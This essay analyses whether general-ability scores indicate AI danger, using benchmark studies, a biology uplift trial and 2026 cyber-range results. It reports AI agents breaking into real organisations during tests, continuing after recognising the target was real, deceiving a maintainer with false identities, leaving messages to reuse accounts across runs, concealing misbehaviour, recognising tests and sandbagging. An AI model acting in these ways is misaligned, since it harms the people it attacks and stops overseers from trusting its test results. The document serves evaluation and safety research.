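Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "intelligent" means. Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with amnesia is still intelligent, and most of us would agree. But Jilk's argument also requires a mind that has no large gap people could exploit and that can build on what it learned yesterday. The latest direct score for that last ability is from 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero. Systems now keep notes and summaries, which plainly help them within a game, but we don't know whether the same methods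 let them remember a lesson a month later. We would learn more about this by running the memory tasks from *A Definition of AGI* on Astra, with those features switched on, than by running another set of games.

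## Does a human-level score show that a system could do serious harm?

Suppose that researchers run those memory tests too, and that some system matches ordinary adults on everything they try. Jilk's sufficiency claim, that P(T|H) is high, implies that the system is likely to be a threat. But a tester has only a score, and at least four things have to be true before a system with that score does harm.

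1. The score reflects a real ability, and not just practice on similar questions.
2. The ability carries over from short, tidy questions to long and messy tasks.
3. At least one of those tasks is seriously harmful.
4. The system has the access and resources to do it, and either a tendency to do it or a user who tells it to.

Suppose, using invented values, that these four steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability of all four is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.17, even though each step is at least 50% likely once the earlier ones hold.

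That product covers only one route to harm. A system that fails at long tasks might still help a criminal with a short one, so the total could be well above 0.17. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying the same factors for every kind of danger, partly because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also point out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next.

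### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists have long dealt with the first two steps in tests for people. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if they forecast something else that matters, such as how well people do at work. A written driving test may measure knowledge of the road rules very well and still be a poor guide to who will crash.

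Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the classic check of construct validity. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its score on a history quiz as well as it predicts its score on a second mathematics test, these results don't show that the first test measures mathematics in particular.

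In people, the average correlation between tests of different abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, so even a short test provides some information about abilities it doesn't cover. Employers and schools rely on this. But researchers have to check separately whether the same is true of machines.

Even within one narrow ability, a machine's score can mean less than a person's. A pupil who can work out how many apples Anna has left can solve the same problem about Ben. But Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing a name in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted language models' results.

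Many tests also have more ordinary faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a real decision. All 26 carried a significant risk in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the results stay meaningful. For example, developers can run WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, as often as they like, so they can adjust a model until it scores well. The risk ratings are partly subjective, and five reviewers who rated the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately.

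### A common factor in machine scores

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the correlations that psychologists find in people. The published version uses scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, downloaded from a public leaderboard in March 2024. They started with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of each other, and kept 591. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73.

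Factor analysis, the usual method for studying such patterns, assumes that a few hidden abilities produce all the scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, L contains the weight of each ability in each test, and e is error. In the version that fitted best, one general ability affected all 12 tests and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% for people.

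This result supports the sufficiency claim, because a model that does well on a dozen such tests will probably do well on another of the same kind, which could be about something harmful.

However, the 12 tests were all verbal or mathematical. None measured spatial reasoning, short-term memory, speed, or the ability to remember anything from one day to the next. A factor that connects the 12 tests doesn't show that a model has abilities nobody tested. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

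Kearns suspects that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, and people have no comparable property that engineers can increase. In Ilić and Gignac's data, general ability had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values that a model learns. That accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Kearns proposes a different statistical model, in which size influences several distinct abilities and those abilities produce the scores. This statistical model fits leaderboard data better than the usual factor analysis does, and it no longer shows a single dominant factor.

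Whether the factor predicts anything matters more for judging danger than what the factor is. Kearns describes encouraging work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who reduced 77 models' scores on seven tests to three numbers, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. Using only the weaker models, they predicted how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks, and their predictions were better than those based on model size or training computation. This shows a kind of predictive validity, but only for the results of other tests.

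Both sets of data describe models from 2024 or earlier. Kearns gives two reasons why such patterns may not last. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the field changes so fast that this year's models are a poor sample of next year's.

### Does general ability predict hazardous knowledge?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the connection with danger more directly in *Safetywashing*, which examined whether tests that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests and used the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most as each model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone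 carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests. So in 2024, a model's general score predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as a student's score on one of those sections predicts their score on the other.

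The last column shows that the amount of computation used to train a model predicted its hazardous knowledge as well as its general-ability score did, which makes the result less impressive for general-ability tests. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, so computation may no longer predict hazardous knowledge as well as the score does.

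The correlations are also high partly because the models were so different. They ranged from a tiny model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest that anyone could download at the time. Among models of similar ability, the same relationship would give a lower correlation. If r is the original correlation and u is the fraction of the original spread in general ability that remains, the new correlation is

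r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls from r = 0.875 to r′ of about 0.41. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the points scatter evenly around a straight line. A general score is therefore good evidence that a leading model knows more hazardous facts than a very weak one, but much poorer evidence about which of two leading models knows more.

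### The biology trial

A model that can answer questions about dangerous biology may or may not be much use to someone in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Finding out how much a model helps requires a study of people using it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates such studies from capability tests because the studies treat the AI system's help as an intervention and measure its effect.

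*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to both the Internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the Internet. Everyone worked alone, without written procedures or training on the equipment, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

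The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Leading models already outperformed experts in tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but access to them made no visible difference to how many people finished.

With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly reduce success or more than double it. Their model gives an 85.5%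 probability of some benefit.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends on handling equipment correctly.

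In the trial's Internet-only group, people who did better on a short test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The models' excellent results on biology tests, however, were a poor guide to how much they would help users in the lab.

The trial also bears on Jilk's premise. The participants all had roughly ordinary human ability or better, a fully equipped laboratory and several weeks, yet 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks, including 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Ordinary ability and good equipment were usually not enough for one person in the time available. One could reply on Jilk's behalf that these people could not share what they learned, whereas every copy of a system doing the same work could have continued from the point that the nine successful participants reached.

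The trial measured uplift, meaning how much mid-2025 models improved what people could do. It doesn't show what a system could do on its own, for instance with laboratory robots, or what an expert could do with the same models. No one seems to have published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models, which may help people considerably more. The trial is good evidence that a model's practical help can fall far short of its high scores, but weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

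### Engineering without research

The gap between passing a test and completing a long task also appears in work done entirely on computers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations," in which an agent tackles the central question of a good research paper that hasn't been published yet, so the agent can't find the answer online. The unpublished paper's authors then judge the agent's work.

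The researchers used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either paper's question.

Two cases are a very small sample, and scientists may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The failure also doesn't place the agents below Jilk's typical human, since most adults couldn't have done the engineering, let alone the research. The study matters here because it shows that AI agents can have one ability without much of another that usually accompanies it in people. The agents could build and run every experiment in a research project, but they had little idea of which experiments were worth running.

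How much this protects people depends on the kind of harm. Breaking into a computer gives clear feedback, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can sustain such work for days. A plan that required months of judging which approaches were promising would be more like the research that the agents failed at. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also reported that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, count the objects in a picture and reason about physical space. Those weaknesses would hinder many harmful projects too, but evaluators should check whether the newest models still have them.

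### Access and a reason to act

A system that can do a harmful task still needs an opportunity and a reason to do it. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave propensities out of their framework. They want evaluators to study separately how willing a system is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. They also say that tests of mental ability are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually do.

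There is some evidence that propensity doesn't simply follow from ability. Ren and colleagues found only a low correlation between general capability and results on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that measures, among other things, how much a model seeks power and harms others. They also found a low correlation for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinions back to them. These findings are old and the tests are artificial, but they don't support the idea that a high general score shows what a system is inclined to do.

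A human user can supply the motive instead. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users try to get round the refusals with tricks known as jailbreaks. In the 2024 data, more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting, with correlations between capability and resistance of −0.31, −0.43 and −0.28 for three kinds of jailbreak. Safeguards have changed a great deal since, so the exact figures no longer matter much. But a general-ability test doesn't measure refusals, so two systems with the same score could differ widely in how easily a criminal could use them.

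Access can change within minutes. Suppose a company connects the system in the opening example to its internal network, and this raises the probability of the last step from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the whole chain then rises from about 0.17 to 0.30, even though the model is the same and would get the same score.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, restrict and interrupt them. They write it as a subtraction,

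G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where t is time, but they acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit. A general-ability test provides some evidence about the first and none about the second. The gap could widen while scores stay the same, for example if a company dismissed the people who check its agents' work.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that inferring danger from human-level ability confuses intelligence with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived thousands of years ago but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that a system reaching human level would not cause abrupt change, because its effects would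 depend on how people used it.

Defenders of the copying-and-speed premise can reply that machines turn ability into power much faster than people did. Humanity took thousands of years to accumulate its tools and knowledge, while a language model starts with a large part of the written record. One adult has little power partly because there is only one of them, but the owner of a capable system can run a million copies. Companies also give AI systems access to email, code and payments because this makes the systems more useful.

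This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from the distinction, but the distinction still holds. Copies need computers, and access needs someone to grant it or a weakness that the system can exploit. Those are facts about the system's surroundings, so a score can't reveal them. An evaluator who considers a capable system safe because it has little power would have to keep checking that this remains true.

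The terms "human-level" and "AGI" don't name any particular abilities. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI's founding definition, for instance, is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize's is about learning new skills efficiently. A system could meet one definition and not the other, and meeting either wouldn't show whether it can find flaws in hospital software. The paper recommends that researchers replace AGI with specific goals, and someone judging a threat has a similar reason to ask about specific abilities.

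### What a high score justifies

A human-level score still helps evaluators decide which systems to test for dangerous capabilities. In an invented example, 20 of 100 systems have a certain dangerous capability. Of those 20, 18 reach human level on a general test, and so do 32 of the other 80. A system that reaches human level therefore has a 36% chance (18 in 50) of having the capability, compared with 20% for an untested system. That is too low to conclude that the system is dangerous, but high enough to justify testing for the capability directly, with realistic tools and plenty of time, before giving the system more access.

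A human-level score is a stronger reason for further testing when it comes from many different tests, the questions are new, and the system has also done well on long tasks. It is also a stronger reason for harms that depend mainly on knowledge or programming than for those that depend on manual skill or scientific judgement, because general ability has so far been a better guide to the first kind.

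A human-level score also weakens the common argument that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. A developer who still wants to call the system safe needs another argument, such as that it can't reach anything important or that its safeguards hold up against determined users. The developer would have to support either claim with evidence that a general-ability test doesn't provide.

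## Can a system below human level in general ability be dangerous?

A low score would be reassuring if a system had to reach human level before it could become a threat. Jilk thinks it does, because people will find any major ability that a system lacks and use the gap to keep control. A short list near the end of *A Definition of AGI* implies otherwise. It covers strategically relevant kinds of AI, some of which can arrive either before or after AGI. Four of them would plainly be dangerous:

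- Pandemic AI could design and produce new pathogens infectious and harmful enough to start a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.
- Self-sustaining AI could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence.
- Recursive AI could do the whole of AI research and development without people, and so produce markedly more advanced systems.

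Whether a dangerous system could arrive before AGI depends partly on how the paper defines AGI. A system must get full marks on all ten abilities, which include keeping a musical beat. A system that attacks energy grids doesn't need rhythm, so it could arrive before AGI without contradicting Jilk, who is concerned only with major abilities. Self-sustaining AI is harder to reconcile with his view. A system that keeps itself running and defends its existence has more or less escaped final control, and if it could do that while lacking a major human ability, the necessity claim would be false. The paper doesn't argue that it could, and gives a reason for doubt by comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

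All four definitions also describe systems that do the work themselves. A system that only helps a person would meet none of them but could still contribute to the same disasters.

### Network attacks by models that failed at simple games

The clearest evidence comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated network for practising attacks. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

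When ARC-AGI-3 launched a few weeks earlier, the best score was 0.50%. It came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps on the range and never finished. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published a score for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model took both tests. It scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed AISI's other range, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But GPT-5.5's results do show that a model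 can do very badly at unfamiliar games and still complete a long attack.

Results on shorter tasks follow the same pattern. AISI estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview then exceeded this trend, solving the six longest tasks on every attempt. Each of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Yet The Decoder reported that spring that no leading model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

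The ranges measure whether a model can plan and sustain an attack once someone has given it network access and told it to attack. They have no active defenders, lack security tools that companies often have, and don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The results may understate what the models can do, because their performance was still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

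Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can count as "below human level" even though most adults couldn't begin the attack, because Jilk's blind-spot argument is about a system's weakest major ability. Both models seem to fit his description, with great strength in one area and a large gap in another.

### Breaches of real organisations

Simulations can't show whether such models would get past the defences of a real organisation, or what they would do if they reached one. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence on both questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models they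 were in a simulation with no Internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

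Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the three. ARC Prize had given Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, less than half of GPT-5.5's. The incidents show that a model can score near zero and still break into a real company. Three incidents are too few to show that lower-scoring models do more harm, and there is no reason to expect that they do.

AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July, two days before Anthropic published its findings. It had been running seven models on two ranges, with the Internet deliberately available and the developers' security filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (about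 a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It says some tasks were misconfigured so that they looked impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other routes, but some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to finish properly. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing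 with real people.

The table lists these events alongside the general-ability scores of the time. The score for Mythos 5 is only a rough guide, because The Decoder gives a figure for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models without naming Mythos 5.

| Period (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Averaged 16 of 32 steps on AISI's range |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | None found | Finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts |
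| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Disclosed in July | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Reached a real company's database |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Two unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests |
| Disclosed in July and August | Claude Mythos 5 | Perhaps about 20% | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems; 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests |

These scores come from ARC Prize's standard set-up. No one seems to have published scores for these models on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, which would show more directly what each model lacked.

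### Why the gaps gave people so little protection

People can control a system by exploiting an ability it lacks only if they notice what the system is doing, know which ability is missing, and have enough time to take advantage of it. The missing ability also has to matter for the system's task.

People can't outwit an intruder they don't know about, however clever they are. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic itself didn't find them until late July.

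A gap in a model's abilities doesn't help defenders much if the attack doesn't depend on the missing ability. Suppose a company knows that a model is very bad at learning new puzzle games. It's hard to see how the company could use this fact to protect a database. Real networks resemble the material that models have learned from, and an attacker can do a lot of damage with familiar methods.

Poor long-term memory seems more likely to hinder an intruder, which might forget what it had learned, but developers can work around this gap by giving a model a very long record to read. *A Definition of AGI* calls this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" and argues that it takes a lot of computing power and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. It may still work well enough for a 20-hour attack. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions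 for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This gave the agents a crude form of memory that outlasted any single run, although nobody had built one for them.

In the case of Mythos 5, by contrast, the gap helped to cause the harm. Early in the run, the model correctly reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be unacceptable if the Internet was real. It then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. A person would be very unlikely to make that mistake. A model that can break into computers but can't tell a real company from an imaginary one is more dangerous than a model with the same skill and better judgement, so Jilk's expectation that a missing ability makes a system easier to control does not always hold.

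Defenders might try to use this weakness by posting a notice that tells any AI intruder the system is real. Such a notice might have stopped the research model, which gave up once it understood where it was, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Opus 4.7, which continued even after it understood.

The computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, is an older counterexample. It has no general ability, and people can understand it completely and know how to remove it, yet fail to clear it from every infected machine because the machines have many owners and some never act. Jilk could reply that a worm can't adapt or defend itself, so it doesn't threaten humanity's control over its future. That seems right, but then the blind-spot argument supports only the claim that people are safe from a determined opponent, not from everything that spreads.

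### In defence of the necessity claim

Jilk claims only that a system with gaps probably wouldn't escape final control, not that it would be harmless. His claim has not failed. AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The registry where Mythos 5 had published its software removed it after about an hour. The software had spread to other computers, but Mythos 5 itself had not. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI says there were no deliberate attempts to break out of its test environment.

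One of Jilk's remarks slightly weakens the defence. He writes that a system could count as uncontrollable as long as it can "move around the Internet". Mythos 5 created accounts, published software and used other companies' computers, so in a loose sense it did move around the Internet. But its testers could still switch off the machines it was running on, which matters more for final control.

The person who refused the malicious code also did roughly what Jilk expects of people, by recognising a deception and declining to go along with it. That is one success for human cleverness, but it doesn't show that a missing ability exposed the agent. The other safeguards had little to do with gaps in the models' abilities. The testers owned the computers, and at AISI a general security monitor noticed unusual traffic. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow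 and depended on human vigilance.

The absence of an escape in these incidents is only weak evidence that people could contain a system that was actively resisting them. In Anthropic's view, its models were pursuing the tasks they had been given and had no goals of their own. A system that isn't trying to escape will stay under control whether or not it is able to get away. An escape could also have gone undetected, though there is no particular reason to suspect one here.

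A defender of Jilk can also question the scores. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3 because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed, a game that takes many hours. Its score on the public games roughly tripled once the harness kept its earlier reasoning. Some of these systems may therefore have been closer to typical human ability than their scores implied, in which case the record contains fewer examples of dangerous systems below human level than it seems to. This is a fair point about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is less clear how much it helps with models that scored below 1%. It also defends the necessity claim in a way that weakens the test, because an evaluator has only the score to go on. If a system near human level can score 7.8%, a low score is weak evidence that a system is safe.

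### Which version of the claim survives?

Jilk excluded systems unlike human minds, so he might say that his claim doesn't cover language models. They are somewhat human-like, since they learn from human writing and use human concepts well enough to deceive people in writing, but they also make mistakes that no person would make. If they are human-like enough for the claim to cover them, it has to be tested against the evidence of 2026. Otherwise, that evidence can't refute the claim, but the claim also offers no reassurance about the systems that developers are building.

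A major gap in a system's abilities is no longer a credible reason to think it can't do serious harm. The known damage to organisations in July was limited, but it happened by accident during tests. A criminal using the same models against a hospital could do much more damage, at least if the hospital had weak defences. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that control can become inadequate before AI surpasses people in every area, when people deploy more limited systems on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

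To cause a permanent loss of control, a system would probably need certain abilities. It would have to hold off alert human opponents for months or years, which probably requires understanding people, remembering what it has learned and recovering when its plans fail. If it lacks one of these abilities, people have a good chance of regaining control, provided that they notice in time and can still reach the machines. Which ability is missing matters much more than whether the system falls short of a typical human overall. In a long struggle, a lack of long-term memory would weaken a system far more than a lack of rhythm.

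People could also lose power without a struggle. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to permanent disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more authority until they have no realistic way to take it back. They could hand it even to a system with serious weaknesses, since its owners might value what it does well and work around the rest. Delegation alone doesn't lead to disempowerment, because institutions can keep the right to decide and the means to replace a system. This route is speculative, and the July incidents are not evidence for it. Still, it means that a weakness people could exploit protects them only if they try to use it while they still can.

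### What this does to the formula

The 2026 evidence suggests splitting P(T|not H), the probability of a threat from a system below human level, according to whether the system has a particular dangerous capability, D:

P(T|not H) = P(T|D, not H)·P(D|not H) + P(T|not D, not H)·P(not D|not H)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system below human level in general ability has a 0.7 probability of causing serious harm if it can carry out a long cyberattack, and a 0.02 probability if it can't. If a tenth of these systems can, the probability that a randomly chosen one causes serious harm is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.088. If half of them can, the probability rises to 0.36, even if their general ability hasn't changed.

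The next table shows how much a poor general-ability score would lower the estimated threat, assuming P(T|H) is 0.8 and the score reduces P(H) from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Share of below-human systems with the cyber ability | P(T) before the test | P(T) after a poor score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.159 | 0.095 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.404 | 0.364 | 10% |

The general-ability test is equally accurate in both rows, but a poor score is less reassuring in the second because more of the threat there comes from systems that should fail the test. A direct test of the cyber ability would be far more informative. If it could rule out D for a system with a poor general score, the same values would put the threat at about 0.03 in either row.

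The incidents are a much weaker reason to raise P(T|not H) if T means permanent loss of control, since no system escaped human control and none seems to have tried. Someone who already found Jilk's argument persuasive could reasonably keep a low probability for loss of control, but would now need a higher one for serious harm.

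## Can a low score be trusted as a limit on what a system can do?

A tester can rule out a dangerous ability only by watching a system fail, and a failure is harder to interpret than a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, which proved that it could carry out the attack. If it had failed all ten, AISI would have known only that ten attempts with those tools and that token limit had failed. A success proves that a model has the tested ability only if the model didn't cheat, for example by finding the answer key.

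Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who muddles a sentence when tired hasn't forgotten the language. Tests measure performance, but judging risk requires knowing competence, because an attacker who fails once can try a different approach.

According to Carro and colleagues, a capability result depends on conditions that include the model's version and settings, the tools it can use, the wording of the prompt and the amount of text the model may produce. "This model can't write working malicious software" therefore means only that one version of the model didn't write any under one set of conditions.

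### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance. A capable model will score badly if testers give it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Small changes in these conditions can change the score a lot, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Good elicitation takes work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for one set of software tasks. METR first tries the model on a small practice set, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

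Even a careful tester can use only the methods that exist at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and further training on a particular task. Most improved test results more than using five times as much computation in training would have, and some more than using twenty times as much. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The techniques help with different tasks, so their gains don't all add up. But a low score can become outdated even if nobody builds a new model. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back when somebody finds a better way to use them.

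Testers can allow for later improvement by calling a system safe only if it scores well below the dangerous level. The size of this margin is partly a guess, because it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real uses and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

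That may overstate how often models consider, unasked, whether they are being tested. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model raised the possibility unprompted in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. This count misses any recognition that the model didn't put into words, so neither figure is a general rate. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol that summer but gave no rate.

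Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score. Students who know they are sitting an exam usually try harder, and a model might too. A model can also misjudge its situation, as Mythos 5 did when it took the real Internet for a simulation. Recognition matters if it changes how the model behaves. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the signals inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognition of a test, the model misbehaved more often in some settings, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. That finding is about how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. For recognition to lower an ability score, the model would also need some reason to do badly.

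GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR found this reassuring because the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't establish a model's propensity to misbehave without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

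This reasoning needs a limit, or no result could count as good news. An improvement is suspicious mainly when developers have trained a model against the same monitor they use to measure its behaviour. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

### Failing on purpose

In experiments, models have sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal that depended on mathematics, then an arithmetic test. The models also came across a document saying that their developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also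 deliberately did worse, though by less.

The experiment practically gave the models a reason to sandbag, so it shows that they could do it, but not that they commonly do. There seems to be no public case of a released model hiding a dangerous ability in a real safety test, but this is weak reassurance because a successful attempt would go undetected.

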